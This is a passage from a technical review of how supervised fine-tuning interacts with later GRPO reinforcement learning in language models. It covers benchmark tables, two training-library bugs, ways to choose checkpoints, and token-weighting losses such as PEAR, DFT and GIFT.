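| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SFT helped in seven of the eight comparisons but made little difference to the strongest model. Yu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to learn from, and that a strong model already produces them without SFT.

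The source of the traces may also have contributed. They came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its 32-billion-parameter version, so the strongest student learned partly from its own responses and had less to gain. The models that had SFT also received more training in total.

Training reward was a misleading guide to test accuracy in these runs. When GRPO started from the base version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the reward kept rising after test accuracy had begun to fall. Doing SFT first reduced this mismatch, and models with SFT generally ended with lower training rewards but equal or better test accuracy. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the mathematics of wireless communication, found that SFT helped two variants of GRPO reach higher rewards sooner, but given the results above, a faster rise in reward doesn't guarantee better test results.

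The vision-language results in *SFT or RL?* and *VideoAuto-R1* favoured skipping SFT. The quality and style of the SFT traces could explain much of the disagreement. When Yu and colleagues switched to traces from a different source, SFT hurt the model's performance on general visual tests more.

A model can also be strong at one task and weak at another. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* compared the two approaches on logic puzzles, using SFT on one collection and GRPO on another. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

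| Base model | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8 | 8.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8 | 13.1 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0 | 49.5 | +41.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0 | 53.3 | +38.3 |

Here the larger models gained more from SFT, but even the largest reached only 15% without it, so none of these models was strong in the way GRPO requires. On mathematics, however, Kang and colleagues found that most SFT datasets lowered the final accuracy of the same Qwen3-4B-Base model. Whether to skip SFT therefore depends on both the model and the task. A developer can check with little compute by sampling the base model on the problems planned for reinforcement learning and counting how many it sometimes solves.

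### Blended training and two software bugs

Several research groups have tried to avoid choosing how much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to do first by combining imitation and reinforcement learning in a single stage. LUFFY adds expert solutions to GRPO's groups of rollouts, while ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training. Their developers reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this advantage to faulty SFT in the baselines.

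The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training models on many processors. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory, it used only the first micro-batch's gradients. With four micro-batches, three-quarters of the examples would have had no effect on the update. The training loss still looked plausible, which helps explain why the bug remained from September 2024 until Limozin and colleagues submitted a fix.

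The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss. It took the mean within each small batch and then averaged those means, which gave more weight to tokens in batches with shorter responses. If one batch has 1,000 response tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the first gets four times as much weight as each token in the second.

On six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% after SFT with both bugs. Fixing only the averaging bug raised this to 49.1%, fixing only the optimizer bug raised it to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. SFT in a separate framework without these bugs gave 53.8%.

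Limozin and colleagues then ran GRPO after the corrected SFT and compared the result with five blended methods. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the best blended method in each column.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of GRPO | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
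| SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Best blended method | 53.2 | 62.5 | 21.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning clearly outperformed the blended methods on mathematics, though one of them, SRFT, did better on other subjects. The 50-step version shows that this advantage didn't depend on extra computation, since it used about 55% as much as LUFFY and 41% as much as ReLIFT.

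The gap between running SFT before GRPO and blending the two kinds of training was largest on Llama, which had been trained on less mathematics beforehand. After SFT, Llama began GRPO with about 60% of the maximum training reward. With the blended methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never exceeded 30%. A blended method has to teach the model to solve problems while relying on its correct solutions, which are rare at first.

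Poor training settings, as well as bugs, distorted the earlier comparisons. SRFT's developers used a learning rate ten times lower for their SFT baseline, along with a larger batch. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that SFT, it scored 48.3%, compared with 53.8% under the settings used for LUFFY and ReLIFT, a loss of accuracy about as large as the two bugs had caused.

These results restore SFT followed by reinforcement learning as a strong baseline, but they don't rule out blended training. Limozin and colleagues didn't test whether a blended stage would help after proper SFT. They reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other methods' scores from the original papers.

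The bugs could have affected research on other questions too. LLaMA-Factory, another popular framework, had the same averaging bug, and it was exposed to the DeepSpeed bug when users moved the optimizer to main memory. Kang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all used LLaMA-Factory for SFT. Comparisons between checkpoints trained in the same way may well still hold, but the best number of epochs could change if each update used only part of its batch.

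### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed training budget, more SFT leaves less for reinforcement learning. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided a fixed number of passes through the data between the two. Reinforcement learning alone did worse than the mixtures, especially on tasks unlike the training data. A small amount of SFT followed by more reinforcement learning gave the best balance of performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

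A pass of reinforcement learning takes far more computation than a pass of SFT, because the model must write several responses to each problem. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) therefore measures the budget in computation. In its mathematical model, performance hardly improves at the start of reinforcement learning, and SFT helps get past this plateau. At small budgets, SFT alone beats reinforcement learning alone. Better pretraining makes it worth spending a larger share of the budget on reinforcement learning, which fits the vision-language results. For a given base model, however, a larger fine-tuning budget shifts the best split towards SFT.

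*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also favours substantial SFT, recommending that it continue until the loss on held-out examples has stabilised but stop before severe overfitting. Models that moved to reinforcement learning too early improved a lot during it, but their final scores were lower. This seems to conflict with the biology result, but in that study each extra pass of SFT meant one less pass of reinforcement learning, which makes long SFT look worse.

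### Repeating the same examples

Kang and colleagues ran the largest study of how SFT affects later reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For each SFT recipe, they ran GRPO at least four times, evaluated several checkpoints from each run, and reported the best result.

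More epochs of SFT usually raised accuracy before RL, but their effect on accuracy after RL depended on the model. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving during SFT for up to four epochs, while its accuracy after GRPO levelled off after two. Qwen3-4B-Base also became much more accurate during SFT, but the more SFT it had, the lower its accuracy after GRPO. In one comparison, training for eight epochs instead of two on the same data gave better results before GRPO but visibly worse results after it.

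With the same SFT budget, two epochs on half of the examples usually did better than one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO. But in some Llama-3-8B runs, repeating a smaller dataset, sometimes with a higher learning rate, helped only before GRPO. Compared with training once on more varied data, it gave MATH-500 accuracy about 5 points higher after SFT but 5.9 points lower after GRPO.

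About two epochs also gave the best final pass@10 for both coding models in Aphale and Liu's larger evaluation, although the margins were small. That doesn't make two epochs a general rule, because an epoch on 5,000 examples involves far fewer updates than one on 500,000, and the learning rate determines how much each update changes the model.

### What 32 epochs do to a model

Liu and colleagues tested an extreme amount of supervised training to see what goes wrong. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B on mathematics solutions and compared a checkpoint after 2 epochs with one after 32. They also measured an earlier, undertrained checkpoint. They chose EvoLM-4B because its developers had kept the test questions out of its pretraining data. In the table, pass@K is pass@1 plus the paper's reported gap between pass@1 and pass@K. The last three columns are for MATH-500.

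| Checkpoint | Training loss | Entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@K | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% | – |
| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% | 22.0% |

The 32-epoch model had a training loss of 0.002, which means it typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 99.8%, so it had almost memorised the examples. Training for this long barely improved pass@1 and lowered pass@K. After 2 epochs, the weights' differences from the base model were moderate and fairly smooth, but after 32, a small share of the weights had moved very far.

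GRPO then improved the 32-epoch model less than the 2-epoch model, raising its average accuracy across mathematics and other subjects by 4.9 points, compared with 7.9. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that reinforcement learning can no longer reshape the model effectively.

The 32-epoch model had larger gradients but smaller weight changes during GRPO. This can happen because Adam-style optimizers divide each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size, so larger gradients don't by themselves produce larger steps. The result is consistent with gradients that partly cancel out, but gradient size alone can't confirm this.

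Large gradients make a complete loss of reward variance less likely. Low entropy may still have reduced the number of useful groups, but something else probably also made learning less effective.

### Repairing an over-trained model

Liu and colleagues propose a repair called Rejuvenation, which they apply between SFT and reinforcement learning. It starts by averaging the over-trained model's weights with those of the base model:

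$$\theta_{\text{fuse}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With α = 0.5, this halves every change that SFT made. The method then undoes the remaining changes in a small set of neurons:

1. Run the base model and the over-trained model on the same responses, and find the positions where their entropies differ most.
2. At each of these positions, estimate how much each neuron contributed to the over-trained model's score for the target token.
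3. Select the top 1% of neurons at each position and combine these selections.
4. In the averaged model, return the weights of the selected neurons to their base-model values.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The overall score is the mean of the mathematics and other-subject averages.

| Starting point for GRPO | Overall before GRPO | Mathematics after | Other subjects after | Overall after |
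|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 10.0 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, averaging only | – | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, full repair | 5.4 | 19.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| 2 epochs, full repair | – | 18.9 | 16.3 | 17.6 |

The repair nearly halved the model's accuracy before GRPO but raised its accuracy after GRPO by 2.6 points. Averaging alone accounted for 2.1 of those points. The benefit of the neuron reset is less certain because it depended on how many neurons were reset. Resetting 0.5% of neurons gave an overall score of 16.7 and resetting 4% gave 15.6, both worse than averaging alone.

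On mathematics, the repaired model almost caught up with the 2-epoch model. Its overall lead came from the other subjects, where the scores are hard to interpret. The three tests are multiple choice. The repaired model scored 12.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 26.2% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would get about 25%, and 6.9% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get at least 10%. Models that score below chance must often fail to give a usable answer, so part of the improvement may come from answering in the right form more often.

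The repair also helped Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, but not in the airline setting. After reinforcement learning, the over-trained model completed 70.3% of retail tasks, the repaired model 77.0% and the moderately trained model 78.3%. On airline tasks, the over-trained model completed 19.9%, the repaired model 17.5% and the moderately trained model 16.1%.

A developer who has kept earlier checkpoints may not need this repair, since starting from the 2-epoch model worked about as well. The repair is more useful when only an over-trained model is available, but it also requires the original base model.

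### Choosing a checkpoint before reinforcement learning

Running GRPO from every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so several studies have looked for a measurement after SFT that predicts the final result. Kang and colleagues tested pass@1, pass@64 and held-out loss, which is the supervised loss on worked solutions that the model hasn't trained on. In the table, the first number in each cell is the rank correlation between predicted and actual post-RL accuracy. The number in brackets is R², the share of variation in post-RL accuracy that the measure explained among checkpoints not used to fit the prediction.

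| Checkpoints compared | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, different amounts of training | 0.75 (0.57) | 0.94 (0.88) | 0.95 (0.87) |
| Mistral, different amounts of training | 0.78 (0.29) | 0.90 (0.79) | 0.92 (0.57) |
| Llama, different datasets | 0.69 (0.58) | – | 0.94 (0.92) |
| Mistral, different datasets | 0.70 (0.73) | – | 0.98 (0.98) |

Pass@64 was a better predictor than pass@1 in every row. Although the study covered hundreds of models, each row rests on only 10 to 17 checkpoints. With 10 checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.78 is roughly 0.3 to 0.95. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores were so close together, so the predictors are untested on the one model where more SFT was harmful.

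The results from EvoLM-4B give some independent support. Pass@1 on MATH-500 slightly favoured the 32-epoch checkpoint, while pass@K correctly favoured the 2-epoch one.

#### When pass@64 works

Pass@64 mainly measures how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@64 is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴. The table compares that value with the share of GRPO groups that would contain both right and wrong answers.

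| Success rate p | Pass@64 | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Pass@64 rises steeply as the success rate goes from 0.1% to 5%. Above 5% it is almost 1, even though the number of mixed groups still varies a great deal. It should therefore work best on hard problems, where checkpoints differ in what they can solve at all. The benchmarks that Kang and colleagues used are suitable because they include many competition problems.

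Aphale and Liu used easier programming tasks, and pass@64 ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932 across their Qwen checkpoints. On 40 problems, that is a difference of 1.4 problems, too little to rank the checkpoints reliably. Pass@10 before GRPO was also unreliable. It ranked the four DeepSeek checkpoints in the same order as their final pass@10 scores, but ranked the five Qwen checkpoints in nearly the reverse order (rank correlation −0.70). A developer could choose harder problems or a smaller k to spread the scores out, but this can't help if GRPO damages a checkpoint in ways that don't show up in its scores before GRPO.

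Pass@k is also less dependable when checkpoints come from different loss functions. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* compared 19 models on logic puzzles and found that ranking them by pass@k with a large k after SFT didn't always match their ranking after GRPO. Pass@1 could be a very poor predictor. One loss trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it gave the best pass@1 after SFT but led to the worst score after GRPO.

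This doesn't directly contradict Kang and colleagues, who varied the data and the amount of training but kept the ordinary supervised loss. Changing the loss can affect how a model spreads probability among possible solutions, and so how easily GRPO can improve it, without much changing how many problems it can solve.

#### When held-out loss and entropy work

Held-out loss can rise during SFT even as accuracy improves. Suppose a valid step in a held-out solution starts with a probability of 0.2, and further SFT reduces it to 0.01 because the model now puts most of its probability on another valid step. The model may still solve the problem, but the loss on the original step rises from 1.6 to 4.6. A rising held-out loss can therefore be a sign that the model is becoming less likely to produce alternatives that GRPO could have used.

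Comparing checkpoints by held-out loss works when they have all trained on the same kind of data. If one has trained on short solutions and another on long ones, each will have a lower loss on held-out solutions like those it trained on, regardless of which is better prepared for GRPO. Kang and colleagues therefore don't use held-out loss to compare datasets. Changing the loss function should cause a similar problem, because some loss functions are designed to leave certain tokens hard to predict.

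Entropy is quicker to measure because it doesn't require checking any answers. When the model and data stay the same, a drop in entropy can be a sign of over-training, as in EvoLM-4B, where it fell from 0.184 to 0.024. But a developer can't choose a checkpoint by highest entropy alone, because in EvoLM-4B the checkpoint with the highest entropy was undertrained and had the lowest pass@1 and pass@K.

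To choose among several checkpoints, Kang and colleagues recommend discarding those with both low accuracy and high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. To predict actual scores, a developer can run GRPO on a few checkpoints and fit a line to the results. Stopping those runs early would save computation but could mislead, because the checkpoint that improves fastest at first may not have the highest final score.

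## Weighting supervised tokens by the model's own probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on text that another model wrote, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on text it generates itself. Several recent loss functions are meant to make the two stages fit together better by taking into account how probable the supervised text is under the model being trained. Most use these probabilities to weight each token's loss, and one changes the targets instead.

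The mismatch builds up over the length of a response. During SFT, the model predicts each token after a prefix from the example, even if it would never have written that prefix. During reinforcement learning, it continues from its own tokens, so one unusual step near the start can lead to a solution unlike any of the examples. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) treats this as a form of exposure bias, a familiar problem in imitation learning, and argues that SFT can change a model's behaviour in situations it rarely reaches. SFT works efficiently when the examples are close to what the model would write anyway.

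Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning While Staying Curious* that their model gave tokens in the SFT data an average probability of 71%, compared with 76% for tokens it had sampled itself. The difference can look small at any single token, but it compounds over the thousands of tokens in a response.

### How PEAR sets its weights

In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a loss called PEAR. It gives a token less weight when the model would be unlikely to continue from there as the example does. The idea comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. For each example, PEAR takes four steps:

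1. Divide each token's probability under the model in training, π_θ, by its probability under the model that wrote the data, π_β:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\beta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

2. Limit the logarithm of this ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3, which keeps the ratio between 0.92 and 1.35.
3. Multiply the ratios of all the later tokens, with a discount γ of 0.999 for each one:

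$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\Delta_j$$

4. Limit the logarithm of G_t to between −10 and 5, then multiply the token's ordinary loss by G_t.

The limits and the discount are there to keep a product of thousands of ratios from becoming enormous or shrinking to almost zero. Training treats G_t as a fixed number, so the model can't reduce its loss by changing the token weights.

PEAR also has two coarser variants. The sequence variant multiplies all the ratios in the response and gives every token the same weight. The block variant divides the response into short blocks, and all the tokens in a block share a weight based on the ratios after that block.

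The table uses an invented four-token response as an example. The three middle weight columns omit the limits and the discount, which the last column includes.

| Token | π_β | π_θ | Ratio | Token variant | Blocks of two | Sequence variant | Token variant, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
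| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The model gives token 1 a higher probability than the data's author did, but the token variant gives it the lowest weight because the example continues with token 2, which the model would choose only a third as often as the author. The limits weaken this effect considerably over four tokens, but over hundreds of tokens even small reductions multiply.

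### Where the weight falls in a long response

The formula has a consequence for the final answer. What follows is a derivation from the formula, not a finding of the paper. The last token has nothing after it, so its weight is always exactly 1. If the limited log ratios average −a, a token k places before the end has a weight of about

$$G_{T-k} \approx e^{-(a+0.001)k}$$

If every ratio sits at the lower limit, a = 0.08 and the weight halves about every nine tokens back from the end of the response. The last ten tokens of a 3,000-token response would then carry 55% of the total weight, compared with 0.3% under the uniform loss. With a = 0.01, they would still carry 10%. PEAR can therefore shift weight towards the answer when the data are unlikely under the model, much as SCALe does by design.

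But poorly matched data don't guarantee this shift, because PEAR's limits aren't symmetrical. One token at the upper limit cancels almost four at the lower one. Suppose the data's author is equally likely to choose either of two tokens at every step, while the model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. Without limits, the log ratio averages −0.09 and weight moves towards the end, but with PEAR's limits it averages +0.11 and weight moves towards the beginning. In practice, the direction depends on the data, and the paper analyses PEAR's weights by size rather than by position.

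Shifting weight towards the answer can't be the whole reason PEAR works either, because the sequence variant also improved on ordinary SFT, and it can't redistribute weight within a response.

### Rankings before and after GRPO

Zhang and colleagues compared PEAR with other losses on SynLogic, a collection of generated logic puzzles. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on about 100,000 correct responses from Qwen3-8B, then ran the same GRPO training on each. The table gives pass@1 in per cent for some of the losses. TALR weights each token by the model's own probability raised to a power. "Probable tokens only" and "improbable tokens only" apply the ordinary loss only to tokens above and below a probability threshold, respectively.

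| Loss used in SFT | Qwen3-1.7B, before GRPO | After | Qwen3-4B, before GRPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.5 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 42.5 |
| Ordinary, light KL penalty | 10.0 | 42.8 | – | – |
| Ordinary, strong KL penalty | 5.0 | 8.8 | – | – |
| TALR | 8.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 36.4 |
| Probable tokens only | 20.0 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 58.8 |
| Improbable tokens only | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 26.3 |
| PEAR, token variant | 20.0 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 63.8 |

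The losses rank differently before and after GRPO. Across all the losses, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.3 for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one.

The ranking also changes with model size. After GRPO, training only on probable tokens ranked close to last on the 1.7-billion-parameter model but second, behind PEAR, on the 4-billion-parameter model. A developer therefore can't assume that the best loss in someone else's comparison will also be best for their own model.

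Some of this movement must be noise. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of 80 puzzles. If two models' results were independent, the difference between them would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. PEAR's lead over ordinary SFT on the smaller model is exactly 15 points, and its lead over the light KL penalty is about two puzzles. Zhang and colleagues write that KL penalties don't improve on ordinary SFT, but in this table the light penalty beat it by almost 13 points.

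The detailed results also list a second PEAR model at the smaller size, with 32.5% before GRPO and 22.5% after, which is worse than ordinary SFT. Its pass@1 and pass@8 before GRPO are identical to those of the 4-billion-parameter PEAR model, so this may be a copying error. For ordinary SFT, pass@8 is 27.5% and pass@128 is 20.0%, but pass@k can't fall as k rises if both figures come from the same evaluation. This weakens the paper's evidence that pass@k ranks different losses wrongly.

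Aphale and Liu attribute such reversals to entropy lost during SFT rather than to the choice of loss. The two explanations can overlap, because a loss that gives more weight to tokens that already have high probability under the model is also likely to lower entropy.

### Results on mathematics and new puzzles

For mathematics, the SFT data were again 100,000 correct responses from Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy after GRPO, averaged over five benchmarks including AIME and MATH-500, with 64 responses per question. The middle column is a control that weights each token by its own ratio, Δ_t, and ignores the tokens after it.

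| Model | Ordinary SFT | Single-step weights | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28% | – | 33% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B | 14% | – | 39% |

Excluding the DeepSeek-distilled model, PEAR gained 3 to 6 points. The single-step weights did worse than ordinary SFT on three of the four models. This supports the argument that the continuation matters, because a token can be plausible by itself and still be followed by text the model would never generate.

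The token variant used in this table may not be the best one. On the SynLogic puzzles with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it reached 45.0% after GRPO, while the sequence variant reached 57.5%, blocks of four 60.0% and blocks of eight 68.8%. Zhang and colleagues recommend blocks as the default because blocks use fewer separate weights, which reduces noise. Only the gap between the token variant and blocks of eight is large for a test of about 80 puzzles.

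The logic-puzzle comparison of GRPO with and without SFT also included PEAR. SFT used SynLogic and GRPO used a different collection, Enigmata, so the comparison shows whether PEAR's benefit carries over to new problems. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on Enigmata puzzles that neither stage had used.

| Model | Ordinary SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 8.4% | 13.1% | +4.7 |
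| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 13.1% | 38.3% | +25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.5% | 59.8% | +10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.3% | 61.7% | +8.4 |

PEAR performed best at every model size, which is better evidence than any single row of the table. It also helped when DAPO replaced GRPO, and it raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, from 37.3% to 57.7%.

PEAR needs the probabilities from the model that wrote the data, and a closed commercial model may not provide them. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B's probabilities for text that Qwen3-8B had written, pass@1 on the puzzles was the same as with Qwen3-8B's own, although the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was only 0.73. PEAR evidently doesn't depend on exact ratios, perhaps because it limits them so tightly.

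### How much of the largest gain is damage avoided

The jump from 14% to 39% on the DeepSeek-distilled model is the paper's most striking result on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a large mismatch between the model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and the new data, which came from a Qwen model. But they don't give the model's score before SFT, so we can't tell whether 39% is better than where it started.

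The distilled model was already good at mathematics before any further training. It averaged 37.5% on six benchmarks in the ORION experiments, with responses capped at about 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek reported 28.9% on AIME 2024 and 83.9% on MATH-500, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured 1% on AIME 2024 and 36% on MATH-500 after ordinary SFT and GRPO, and 14% and 72% after PEAR and GRPO.

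So ordinary SFT seems to have badly damaged a capable model, and GRPO didn't repair it. PEAR prevented most of the damage, but the model may still have finished below where it started. The comparison is rough because the token limits and sampling settings could differ, and a shorter limit would hurt a model that writes long solutions. Even so, most of the 25-point gain probably comes from PEAR preserving ability rather than adding it. Going straight to reinforcement learning is also worth considering for a model like this.

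### How far the weights move during GRPO

If PEAR prepares a model better, GRPO should have less to correct. Zhang and colleagues measured how much training changed the singular values of each weight matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs. PEAR changed these values more during SFT than the other losses did, and GRPO then changed them least in the models trained with PEAR. PEAR's gradients also pointed in directions closer to those of GRPO.

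Both results fit the explanation, but the first is weak evidence for it. Singular values don't capture direction, so a matrix could rotate a long way without changing them. Small changes during reinforcement learning aren't necessarily a good sign either. The EvoLM-4B model with 32 epochs of SFT also changed less during GRPO than the one with 2 epochs, and it improved less.

### Dynamic fine-tuning and proximal SFT

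Two older methods served as baselines for PEAR. The first, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), comes from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) and weights each token's loss by the token's current probability, p. Gong and colleagues also compared DFT with VCORE. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that ordinary SFT, viewed as reinforcement learning, gives each example token an implicit reward of 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Multiplying by p cancels the 1/p factor. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the gradient on the token's raw score falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, so the model barely learns it.

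In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) compared DFT with ordinary SFT before and after DAPO. They also tested two losses of their own that take the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. One uses the same formula as DFT, and the other drops tokens that rank too low among the original model's alternatives. The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks.

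| Loss used in SFT | Accuracy before RL | After | Pass@16 before RL | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| Frozen probabilities | 36.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| Frozen, dropping tokens | 39.2 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

DFT led ordinary SFT by 13 points before reinforcement learning and trailed it by 3 afterwards. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its lead shrank from 14 points to 3. The researchers attribute this to a feedback loop in which DFT gives probable tokens more weight, making them even more probable and improbable tokens less so. When they tracked a model during DFT, the probabilities of tokens that were likely at the start moved towards 1, and those of the least likely tokens moved towards 0. Freezing the probabilities used for weighting prevents this feedback.

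These results complicate the conclusion from PEAR's single-step control. The frozen weights are also computed one token at a time, yet they led to better results than ordinary SFT after reinforcement learning on both models. Weighting by the continuation may therefore be one of several approaches that work, and the source of the probabilities also seems to matter.

DFT's advantage before reinforcement learning isn't dependable either. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues found that DFT scored 35.9% and ordinary SFT 23.5%, while Wang, Gu and colleagues found 48.4% for DFT and 48.5% for ordinary SFT. The first group trained for one epoch on a general mathematics dataset, and the second trained for three epochs on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary SFT scored much higher in the second setup, so DFT's large lead in the first may be due more to a weak baseline than to DFT.

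*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows its method from PPO. It compares each example token's probability under the current model with its probability under a recent copy. Once the probability has risen by 28%, the token stops contributing to the update until the copy is refreshed. The tokens that reached this limit most often were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so the method mainly slows the model's adoption of a new style of reasoning.

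| Model and SFT loss | Mathematics before RL | After | Other tests before RL | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 47.99 | 52.40 | 57.90 | 59.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, proximal | 46.98 | 53.31 | 61.26 | 64.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 36.80 | 40.53 | 50.49 | 53.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, proximal | 35.93 | 41.77 | 59.25 | 61.96 |

On mathematics, both models scored about a point lower with proximal SFT than with ordinary SFT before reinforcement learning, and about a point higher after it. About two-thirds of proximal SFT's larger final lead on the other tests comes from IF-Eval, which measures instruction following. Ordinary SFT on long mathematics solutions had badly damaged this ability, and reinforcement learning on mathematics did not reward recovering it.

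Zhang and colleagues report that PEAR beat both DFT and proximal SFT after GRPO, on mathematics and on the puzzles. On the puzzles, even PEAR's worst configuration beat them.

### GIFT: softer targets instead of weights

Ordinary SFT uses a one-hot target, which puts all the probability on the example's next token and none on anything else. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, argue that this removes alternatives that reinforcement learning could have explored. Their method instead looks for the target distribution q that maximises

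$$\beta\,q(y_t^*) - D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where y*_t is the example's token and π_base is the model before SFT. The solution is

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta\,\mathbb{1}[y=y_t^*]}$$

where the indicator is 1 for the example's token and 0 for any other, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This multiplies the odds of the example's token by e^β and keeps the other tokens in their original proportions. As β grows, the target approaches the one-hot target of ordinary SFT. The formula has the same shape as the best policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is why Zhao and colleagues see it as a natural first step towards that stage.

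They fine-tuned two base models for six epochs on 10,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO on 10,000 other problems. The table gives the average percentage accuracy after GRPO on six mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| First stage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.92 | 26.26 |
| Ordinary SFT | 55.06 | 34.12 |
| DFT | 50.91 | 31.33 |
| Proximal SFT | 56.33 | 35.47 |
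| One-hot target mixed with 1% of the base model's | 55.45 | 34.19 |
| GIFT | 59.55 | 39.07 |

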